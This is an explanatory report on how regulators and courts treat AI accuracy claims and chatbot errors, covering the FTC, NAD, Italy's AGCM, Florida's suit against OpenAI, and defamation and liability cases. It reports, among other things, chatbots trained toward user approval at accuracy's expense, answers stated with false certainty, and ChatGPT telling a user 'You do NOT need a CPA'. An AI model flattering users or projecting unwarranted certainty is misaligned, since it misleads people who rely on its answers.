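The FTC interpreted "robot lawyer" as a claim that the service applied the relevant law to a customer's situation and avoided complications such as filing deadlines. Those claims could be checked, whereas the phrase itself sounds like puffery because nobody takes it literally. The FTC could then rely on the company's lack of evidence for the claims, without measuring how often the letters were wrong.

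In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The payment equals about 900 annual subscriptions at $36 every two months, a price the company charged for a time. In letters to members of the public, the FTC explained that the order also bars the company from advertising that an online product can perform any professional service like a human, unless the company has evidence.

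Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became the FTC's chairman, supported the case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as other industries, not regulating AI as such. He also doubted that the public would benefit if lawyers' licensing rules stopped a company from honestly advertising something less than a lawyer.

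Workado sold a detector for AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate on text from many different models, a claim precise enough to be easily disproved. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model was trained to handle only academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

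The FTC did not make Workado pay anything, but warned that each later violation of the order could cost the company up to $53,088. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making any new claim about a detector's effectiveness. The FTC approved the final order 3–0.

The FTC (2025) alleged that Air AI advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff, but most of the complaint concerned promised earnings and refunds. The FTC also alleged that customers lost roughly $19 million, according to CFO Dive. In a proposed settlement of March 2026, Air AI and its operators agreed to stop selling business opportunities, and the FTC suspended most of an $18 million judgment because they couldn't pay it.

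Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These two limits are equal, so hospitals couldn't tell from them how a critical error differed from a severe one. The company had also announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, which would include about 54 severe hallucinations at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

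Supporting such a claim takes a very large test. A reviewer who checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors.

Texas announced its settlement with Pieces in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces must either explain its measures clearly to customers or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid no money, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

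The SEC's cases concern what companies told clients and investors. Delphia, an investment adviser, claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both settled in March 2024. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto, which sold voice software for drive-through restaurants, and imposed no fine. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were making them by hand.

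The FTC was still bringing similar cases in 2026. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes a challenge to "AI-powered" marketing services that, the FTC alleged, did not use AI. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports on a 20-year order that resulted from advertisements for AI that supposedly listened to people. Many of these cases depend on the allegation that the AI didn't exist or couldn't do the job, so a chatbot that is usually right but always sounds certain is much harder to challenge.

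### Why the FTC cancelled its Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing service that had a feature for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 a majority of the FTC's commissioners alleged that this feature was illegal because it gave Rytr's customers the means to deceive others, and because generating reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr accepted an order that banned it from selling any service for writing reviews.

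The FTC cancelled that order on 22 December 2025. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and fellow commissioner Mark Meador concluded that the facts alleged in 2024 did not amount to a violation. They wrote that supplying the means of deception can be illegal if a company provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that a buyer will use its product to deceive. They found none of these in the complaint against Rytr. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that anyone published them.

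Ferguson and Meador rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint didn't show that the service was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any injury would outweigh the service's benefits. They also cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the FTC's first under that plan.

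The reversal does not protect false claims about a product. The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and the order itself cites DoNotPay as an example. Rytr's offence, if there was one, was what its tool could write, so the commissioners' reasoning makes it harder to treat a language model as illegal merely because it can produce falsehoods, if it also has honest uses. *Comments of Free Press* (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026) points out that the FTC's proposed 2026 statement on AI accuracy also separates deliberate distortion from hallucination.

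### Advertising standards bodies

The American advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to review national advertisements. It can't fine anyone. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, partly because it can refer them to the FTC if they refuse.

The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) concerns a web page where Apple put "Available Now" above a list of AI features for the iPhone 16. The phone went on sale in September 2024, but its image tools and connection to ChatGPT came in December, and a feature that picks out important notifications followed in March 2025. Improvements to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, were still unavailable when the case closed that April.

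Apple replied that it had told customers about the delays in a footnote, press releases and support pages. The NAD found this insufficient because the footnote led to small text that contradicted the headline, and because the other documents were on separate pages. The NAD accepted a revised page with a bold notice directly under each Siri claim. Apple disagreed with the findings on features it had since released, but promised to follow the recommendations.

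One of the challenged claims was that connecting Siri to ChatGPT would give users "even more expertise". The NAD asked whether the feature was available yet, but not whether ChatGPT had the expertise. It could check availability by comparing a few dates, but to check expertise it would have had to define the term and test ChatGPT for it.

The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) covers claims about an assistant for office workers. Microsoft advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data", without mentioning that it could handle at most 80,000 words when summarising and 3,000 when rewriting. The NAD decided that customers could reasonably take this to mean that Copilot had no important limits. But it didn't object to the omission, because Microsoft's diagnostic data and customer complaints showed that few people reached the limits. A chatbot company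 couldn't safely rely on complaints to show that its error rate is unimportant, because users don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

Microsoft had less success defending its productivity claims. It advertised that 67% of users felt more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after longer. According to the *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025) from BBB National Programs, which runs the NAD, the study behind these figures measured perceived productivity and was a poor fit for an objective claim. Microsoft had already withdrawn several more precise figures, including a claim that users finished everyday tasks 29% faster. BBB National Programs reports that Microsoft agreed to clarify the remaining claims.

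The NAD has also reviewed accuracy claims. In December 2025 it examined a baby monitor whose maker advertised AI that could detect crying and laughing. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* reports that the company's own tests showed about 78% accuracy for crying and 89% for laughing, and that the monitor worked only at certain distances. The NAD recommended that the company clearly disclose these limits. In 2026 it examined two systems that detect falls. SafelyYou advertised "over 99% accuracy" for one of them, according to Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* (2026). Mon's *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (2026) reports that the inquiry into the other, made by Kami Vision, was the NAD's fourth on AI in 12 months.

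Katten adds that the NAD started all its 2025 AI cases itself, although competitors can also bring challenges. AI companies may be reluctant to challenge a rival's advertising claims because they make similar ones themselves.

In August 2026, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, guidance on AI assistants that tells advertisers to hold evidence for any objective claim about what a product can do. For example, a company that claims its app can calculate the nutrients in a meal from a photograph needs evidence that the app is accurate. The ASA also advises against implying that AI can replace a qualified therapist. It is less strict about vague promises of productivity, which it may treat as puffery, as it once did with a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems".

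The ASA's rules apply only to advertisements, and the ASA states in its guidance that it can't comment on what an AI product does. It could therefore act against a poster that calls a chatbot a doctor, but not against a chatbot that answers medical questions in a doctor's tone. People probably form much of their trust in a chatbot while using it, and the guidance doesn't cover how the chatbot presents itself then.

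### Names and lasting beliefs

A product's name can mislead even if the company also publishes accurate warnings. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla's website warned that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that this warning contradicted the names and did not remedy the violation.

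An administrative judge found Tesla's use of "Autopilot" misleading and proposed suspending its licences for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its advertising. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences.

"Autopilot" makes no numerical claim, and people could reasonably disagree about what it means, since aircraft with autopilots still need pilots. The case shows that a general term can get a company into legal trouble despite its small print. But the department could threaten Tesla's state licence to sell cars, and no regulator has that power over a chatbot company. A name that encourages drivers to look away from the road is also more obviously dangerous than a slogan about PhDs.

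Banning a claim doesn't remove the beliefs it has created. Warner-Lambert advertised for about half a century that its mouthwash Listerine helped against colds, until the FTC found in 1975 that it didn't. The FTC ordered the company to include a correction in its next $10 million of advertising, roughly what it spent in a year. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1977 but removed the correction's opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising". Later studies found that the corrections weakened the false belief without eliminating it.

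DoNotPay and Workado had to notify their customers but didn't have to run corrective advertisements. Customer notices don't reach people who saw the original claims and then used another company's product. A corrective advertisement for a chatbot would also be harder to write than Listerine's. Listerine never prevented colds, but a chatbot often gives the answer an expert would, so the advertisement would have to explain when the chatbot doesn't.

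### Professional titles

Some states avoid arguments about puffery by restricting words that suggest a professional licence. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing limits on health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's care or advice. The law covers a product's functions as well as its advertising, so it applies to a chatbot that introduces itself as a nurse. Health licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a banned term counts as a separate violation.

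Nevada and Illinois passed narrower laws on mental health in 2025. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. States are also using older consumer protection laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) cites the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that state regulators are focusing on AI products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals. The firm called Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, a landmark example. Regulators generally don't object when a licensed professional uses AI as a tool.

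These laws set a clear rule for words such as "doctor" and "therapist", but companies can easily avoid using them. "PhD-level" refers to an academic degree, for which no state board issues a licence. AB 489 would stop a chatbot from claiming to be a nurse, but it would not necessarily stop one that is openly a machine from giving detailed medical advice in a confident voice.

### The risk of publishing a number

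An investigator can test an accuracy claim by running the product on a few hundred examples and comparing the results with the advertisement. Challenging a phrase like "PhD-level expert" is harder, because the investigator has to show what customers understand by it, choose a fair test, and defend both against the company's lawyers. Regulators have limited staff, so they have good reason to prefer cases about accuracy claims. They have acted against more general language mainly when a company had little or nothing to support it, as with the "robot lawyer", or when a misunderstanding could kill someone, as with "Autopilot".

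This gives companies an incentive not to publish error rates. Pieces got into legal trouble because it told hospitals how often its software hallucinated. A competitor that advertised "trusted clinical intelligence" and published no error rate would have been harder to pursue. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a chatbot company to remove the figures from its advertising and praise its product only in general terms.

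A language model's error rate depends heavily on the questions, as the conflicting tests of election answers showed. A company that publishes an honest figure from its own tests could therefore still be accused of leading customers to expect the same accuracy on harder questions. It can reduce that risk by naming the test and the kinds of question it covers, but this takes more space than a slogan.

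The payments so far are too small to deter a large company. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could no longer use one of its main legal powers to recover customers' money. Legal costs, bad publicity and years of supervision are probably stronger deterrents, and they may deter a small company such as Workado more than a company with a billion users.

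Seven settlements are a small sample, and regulators tend to choose cases they expect to win. The absence of a penalty for "PhD-level expert" therefore doesn't mean the phrase is lawful. In Florida's suit against OpenAI, a court may have to consider the company's more general advertising.

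## Law on wrong answers and warnings

A company can mislead customers by failing to tell them something they need to know. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, applied this idea to chatbots in three cases involving the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral AI, and Scaleup, whose service Nova AI gives users access to several chatbots. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), all three cases ended with commitments from the companies and no finding that anyone had broken the law.

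### Italy's case for a warning

The AGCM accused the companies of not telling users clearly enough that chatbots hallucinate. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, a law firm's commentary on the DeepSeek and Nova AI cases, explains that the AGCM regards this information as essential for choosing between competing chatbots. The AGCM's position goes further than the American rule, under which silence alone is not deceptive. The AGCM pursued DeepSeek even though its chatbot was free and the company said it had run no advertising campaigns in Italy.

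When the case began in April 2025, DeepSeek already displayed the warning "Generated by AI, for reference only" under the box where users type, and a similar line inside answers on medical, legal and financial topics. Both were in English, even when the user wrote in Italian. AGCM (2025) criticised the wording as generic. Users can't tell from "for reference only" that an answer may be false. The phrase also wouldn't have counted as a medical disclaimer in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

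When the AGCM examined Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, on 10 April 2025, it found no warning about wrong answers in the chat window or on the home, registration or login pages. That information appeared only in the terms of service and on a help page, neither of which was in Italian. Mistral argued that it had not offered Le Chat to Italians until 29 May 2025, when it began a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad. It added that a pop-up showed new users the terms, and that Le Chat generally advised people to check its answers where necessary. According to AGCM (2026), Mistral also argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate.

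Companies elsewhere could also use that last defence, that leaving out a warning misleads nobody because hallucination is common knowledge. But someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes may still not know how often a particular one does, or that a detailed and well-organised answer can be wrong. The AGCM accepted Mistral's commitments, so it did not have to decide whether the defence was valid.

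The table translates the new permanent warnings, which appear under the typing box.

| Service | New warning | When it appears in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | The user writes in Italian |
| Le Chat, website | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more" | The browser is set to Italian |
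| Le Chat, app | "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more" | The app is set to Italian |

DeepSeek must also show the warning on its registration page, before the sign-up button, and add an Italian notice to answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance. Mistral must link to its terms from the registration and login pages and from its listings in the Apple and Google app stores, so people can read them before downloading. In its formal offer to the AGCM, the *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, Mistral said it would not choose the warning's language from the user's messages because this would require processing more data and the screen would keep changing for people who write in several languages.

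Nova AI had carried no warning, according to BDK Advokati. Scaleup added a permanent one in Italian and agreed to explain that the service is a single interface to several chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers. Without that explanation, a customer might assume Nova AI had checked one chatbot's answer against another's.

Mistral's new terms contain the plainest denial of authority. They state that its products, which include Le Chat, "are not authoritative or infallible sources of information" and that users shouldn't treat them as their only source of truth. Few customers are likely to read these terms.

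DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, changing its post-training and prioritizing authoritative sources when the model looks things up. The AGCM's decision sets no target, so it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken this promise. The promises about warnings are easier to enforce. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments and 120 days to report back, and it could be fined between €10,000 and €10 million for ignoring them.

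The AGCM judged the new warnings effective because of their wording, language, visibility and links. It praised DeepSeek's use of the word "always", for example. But it cited no test of whether users notice the warnings or check more answers because of them. Except on sensitive topics, the warnings are the same for every question, and none gives an error rate. Italy has brought DeepSeek's and Mistral's warnings roughly up to the standard of the one-line warning that ChatGPT already displayed.

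The cases also led to a dispute over whether a chatbot is a search engine. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek and Le Chat work as AI search engines, which would put them under the EU's Digital Services Act and AGCom's supervision. It described them as gateways to digital knowledge that are gradually replacing ordinary search. The AGCM tested this by typing "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM concluded that a chatbot is more than a search engine. AGCom's description is closer to the idea of an oracle. AGCom also reserved the right to act separately, so the companies could still face a second regulator.

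### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

American regulators have worried less about accidental errors than about deliberate ones. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed in the Federal Register on 7 July 2026, assumes that companies promise customers, openly or by implication, the best answer their systems can give. Under the proposal, which exempts hallucinations, a company that deliberately makes its system give a worse answer without prominently disclosing this may therefore be deceiving customers in violation of Section 5.

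The FTC's main concern in the proposal is political. Its announcement described companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). The agency also criticised Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it said appears to force companies to alter outputs for ideological reasons, and argued that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict. President Trump had ordered the FTC in December to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0.

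In a policy statement, the FTC explains how it interprets existing law, but it would still have to prove deception in each case. Under this interpretation, a company could face FTC action if its chatbot secretly favoured one party's account of a disputed event, but not if the chatbot confidently invented a voting deadline. Yet a voter who trusts the invented deadline also expects the best answer the system can give.

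### Would training for approval count?

Companies could also sacrifice accuracy to please customers. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot. The first answers 92% of questions correctly and 70% of testers like it, while the second answers 88% correctly and 80% like it. The company releases the second and doesn't mention the comparison. Its customers get four more wrong answers in every 100 than they would have from the first version.

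The FTC's premise seems to cover this choice. The company knowingly supplied a less accurate product for its own benefit, and a customer who acts on a false answer is just as badly off whether the motive was revenue or ideology. Section 5 doesn't require proof of motive. OpenAI made an explicit promise, according to Fortune, when it advertised GPT-5 as giving "the best answer, every time". A company could avoid the problem by disclosing its choice, but a disclosure in a technical report or blog post would probably not be prominent enough.

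The counterargument is that approval and accuracy usually overlap. Raters often prefer correct answers, and developers rely on their judgement partly because most questions have no answer key. A developer who trains on ratings normally expects better answers overall. If the model also learns to guess, its false answers look exactly like the hallucinations that the FTC exempts. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is therefore an awkward example, because the company didn't report knowingly trading accuracy for approval.

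The premise is also too broad if read literally. If "the best answer they can give" took no account of cost or speed, almost every chatbot company would be breaking its promise. A free chatbot that runs on a small model gives worse answers than its maker's best model could, and so does one that replies in two seconds instead of thinking for ten minutes.

Training a model for approval is therefore probably not enough on its own to support a case. A record showing that a company knowingly released a less accurate version because customers preferred it would fit the FTC's reasoning much better, even though the FTC wrote the proposal with ideology in mind. Outsiders rarely see such records, but the FTC can demand them in an investigation.

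Removing hedges would be harder to fit into a policy about suppressing accuracy. If a company trains its model to write "1912" instead of "probably 1912", the answer is no more or less accurate, but it appears more reliable. The ordinary deception test could cover that because it depends on the impression customers get, but the FTC would have to show that people take a plain answer as a claim of certainty.

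### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center were among the groups that objected to the proposal. The free-speech argument against it starts from the idea that a developer's decision about how a model should discuss abortion or immigration is an editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government can't interfere just to improve the balance of opinion. A court might take a similar view of a company that shapes its own model's answers.

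Enforcement could also depend on the politics of whoever runs the FTC. Post-training shapes every commercial chatbot's answers, so there is no untouched version to compare them with. Officials would have to decide which answers show ideological distortion and which merely differ from their own views. A company might drop a defensible answer to avoid an investigation.

The FTC's best reply is that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. On this view, a company may give its chatbot any politics it likes, as long as it doesn't sell the product as neutral. But a rule requiring companies to disclose that they have steered a model ideologically could be hard to defend. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more willing to uphold required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and few companies would accept that such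 a statement about their model meets that standard.

This objection is weaker against a rule about ordinary accuracy. A polling station's closing time is a matter of fact, and a company can measure how often its chatbot gets such facts wrong. The FTC's proposal is therefore easier to defend as a rule about broken promises than as a rule about ideology, although it concentrates on ideology.

The public had until 31 July to comment, and the Federal Register showed 40 comments late that month. At the end of August, it still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date.

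### Florida's claims about reliability

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. Much of the complaint concerns children, suicide and violence, but a shorter part alleges that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as reliable although it is "shockingly unreliable", a claim no court has decided.

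The Florida Attorney General bases this claim on the advertisements about farms and tamales, posts about health care, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent outperformed people on realistic data science tasks. That statement is specific enough to test, and OpenAI may well be able to support it. More broadly, the complaint alleges that the promotions as a whole lead people to expect reliable help with almost anything.

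The evidence of unreliability varies in quality. The complaint cites the broadcasters' study of news answers and alleges that about 45% of inquiries about world events produce errors and misrepresent the news. But that figure counts answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing, and fewer than half as many had major accuracy problems.

The complaint also quotes conspiracy theories from a *Washington Post* review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, including a claim that school shootings are a tool of the "deep state". These examples show that ChatGPT has produced such statements, but not how often. The complaint omits what the users had written first, which matters because a chatbot that agrees with a conspiracy theorist has a different fault from one that volunteers the theory to someone asking about the news.

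Lawyers' use of ChatGPT provides better evidence of harm. The complaint describes fines of $10,000 in California, $5,000 in New York and $1,000 in Florida for lawyers who relied on ChatGPT's false legal research. Mark Klingensmith, a Florida appeals judge, is quoted as saying that he has seen more filings with AI misuse over time. OpenAI can answer that lawyers have a duty to check their sources and that it tells every user to do so in its contract.

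In the example that best fits the complaint's theory, ChatGPT assured a user in a tax answer, "You do NOT need a CPA" (certified public accountant). One answer doesn't establish a pattern, but this one shows how an authoritative tone can keep a user from consulting the person most likely to catch the mistake.

Florida alleges that these harms are substantial, outweigh the product's benefits and are not reasonably avoidable. These allegations closely follow the usual American test for an unfair practice. Avoidability may be the hardest part to prove, because the chat screen warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida can reply that the warning doesn't identify which answers are false, and that people can't avoid an error they have no way of noticing.

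So far, OpenAI has mainly contested where the case should be heard. It moved the suit to federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court. In September the federal court sent it back, deciding that it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rely on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had misled anyone. If the case goes further, OpenAI could argue that its broad slogans are puffery and that its warnings and contract correct any false impression.

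On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI barred from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and from developing new models without independent safeguards. The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language. An order on that point would apply to how a chatbot presents itself in conversation, which advertising rules mostly do not regulate.

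The motion argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such restraints: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Altman's calls for caution were about the dangers of powerful AI, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI exaggerated the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as the latest event and the case as still under deliberation.

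### Who pays for a false answer

Someone who has already lost money because of a false answer usually has to sue, and the results have varied.

| Case | Disputed statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada, 2024 | A passenger could claim a discount after flying | The airline had to pay |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, United States, 2025 | A radio host had faced a claim of embezzlement | OpenAI won |
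| Hangzhou Internet Court, China, 2026 | A university campus was in the wrong place | The developer won |
| Doctors' association against Google, Germany, 2025 | A description of an operation | Google won |
| Campact against xAI, Germany, 2025 | A campaign group received public money | Temporary order against xAI |

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. A tribunal in British Columbia decided that he had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It also rejected what it understood to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its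 own actions. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

The amount was small, but the reasoning applies to any company that uses a chatbot to answer questions about its own prices or rules. Air Canada wrote the policy, so it could easily have checked this answer. The case is weaker support for holding OpenAI or Google liable for a mistake about somebody else's rules, because a developer can't check each answer from a chatbot that covers every subject.

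Warnings mattered much more in *Walters*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the document, and he knew that it made mistakes. He soon established that the story was false and never published it. The court also found no evidence of negligence or of the higher level of fault required for a public figure, and Walters had suffered no measurable loss.

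Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. The case would have been harder if a user who had received no specific warning had believed the accusation and repeated it to Walters's employer. Still, the ruling gives companies a reason to keep general warnings on the screen, whether or not they change what people do. A company can encourage customers to rely on its chatbot in advertising and later argue in court that no reasonable person would have done so.

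The Hangzhou court rejected the user's claim over the chatbot's wrong answer about a campus and its offer to pay 100,000 yuan. It reasoned that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its developer's behalf, so the offer created no debt. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The developer had displayed warnings and taken accepted technical steps to reduce errors, and the user hadn't shown that the answer caused real loss. The warnings helped show that the developer had taken reasonable care, but they were only part of its defence. The court expected more direct warnings when an answer could affect a major interest such as someone's safety.

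In Germany, a doctors' association asked a Frankfurt court to stop Google from showing an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. It argued under competition law that a dominant search engine was harming doctors with false information. The court refused in September 2025 because it didn't find the summary false when read as a whole, not because Google had warned users that AI makes mistakes. It left open the possibility that a false summary could break competition law.

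A Hamburg court was stricter later that month. xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group, received public money. Campact denied this, and the court temporarily barred xAI from repeating the claim. It treated the post as xAI's own statement of fact, although a program had written it. The post was public and appeared under Grok's account, so the court had more reason to treat it as published than it would for an answer in a private chat with one user.

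These courts applied different laws, so their rulings conflict less than they seem to. A warning helps a company most when the court asks whether a reader believed the answer or whether the company took reasonable care, and least when the company was describing its own business or had published the claim to everyone. Most questions that people ask an oracle, such as those about taxes or symptoms, would lead to the first kind of case, so the company's warnings are likely to help its defence even if users no longer read them.

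### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union will apply new product liability rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

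Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not apply to a valid claim. Warnings also protect companies less than they protected the developers in Georgia and Hangzhou, because the directive's introduction states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presents it. Advertising a chatbot as a medical expert could therefore raise the standard it has to meet.

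However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only individuals, not companies, can claim. The table applies only if a court accepts a wrong answer as a defect.

| Loss caused by a wrong answer | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury from a dangerous dose of medicine | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home from bad repair advice | Yes |
| Destroyed family photographs on a computer | Yes |
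| A tax penalty or a bad investment | No |
| Damage to machinery used only for business | No |
| Harm to someone's reputation | No |

The rules therefore don't cover many of the losses people are most likely to suffer from bad answers. A farmer who ruins a commercial crop on ChatGPT's advice would have no claim under the directive, and neither would a customer who misses a refund deadline.

Even for injuries, a chatbot company could argue that a wrong answer is information, not a product defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The court decided that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introduction likewise states that information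 is not a product.

A claimant could reply that a newspaper only prints a columnist's words, whereas a chatbot's software generates the answer, and that software that recommends a poisonous dose has failed at the task it was sold to perform. This seems the better argument when a company sells the chatbot for health questions, but judges will have to decide how far it extends to a general chatbot.

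Companies could also argue, as DeepSeek did in Italy, that nobody knows how to eliminate hallucinations, so the public isn't entitled to expect a chatbot without them. That argument would not excuse every error, because a court could still ask whether the company could have made the answer safer, for instance by having the model look up the dose or decline to give one.

The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. People who lose only money must still rely mainly on national law, and may have to prove that the company was careless and that it was reasonable to trust the answer.

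## Proposals for honest disclosure and trials of them

Lawsuits over false answers usually start after someone has relied on one, but companies could tell people beforehand how reliable a model is. Proposals for such disclosure range from a line of small print, which costs a company almost nothing, to a legal duty that could change how the company trains its models.

A useful disclosure makes people doubt a model's wrong answers but keep trusting the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. If a warning makes users reject 100 answers at random, they avoid about 5 errors but lose about 95 correct answers. If a different signal makes them reject 100 answers that include 40 of the errors, they lose only 60 correct ones. A trial that counts only the errors people reject can therefore make a crude warning look better than it is.

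### A fixed disclaimer

Most chatbots already carry a general notice about errors, and Italy's competition authority has obtained clearer ones from several companies. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) collects examples of chatbot notices. In August 2023, ChatGPT's notice warned of inaccurate information about "people, places or facts". By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced it with a reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which no longer said what kinds.

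Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this kind of reminder on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses, then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Students who saw a prominent warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning.

The title overstates the result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning might have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote the cases so that both diagnoses fitted. A student who switched was therefore not clearly wrong, and the trial can't distinguish overreliance from justified trust. The students were also sceptical, and gave the advice about half the weight that people gave advice on average in earlier research.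 Kıyak and colleagues suggest that a warning has little further effect on people who already doubt the adviser that much.

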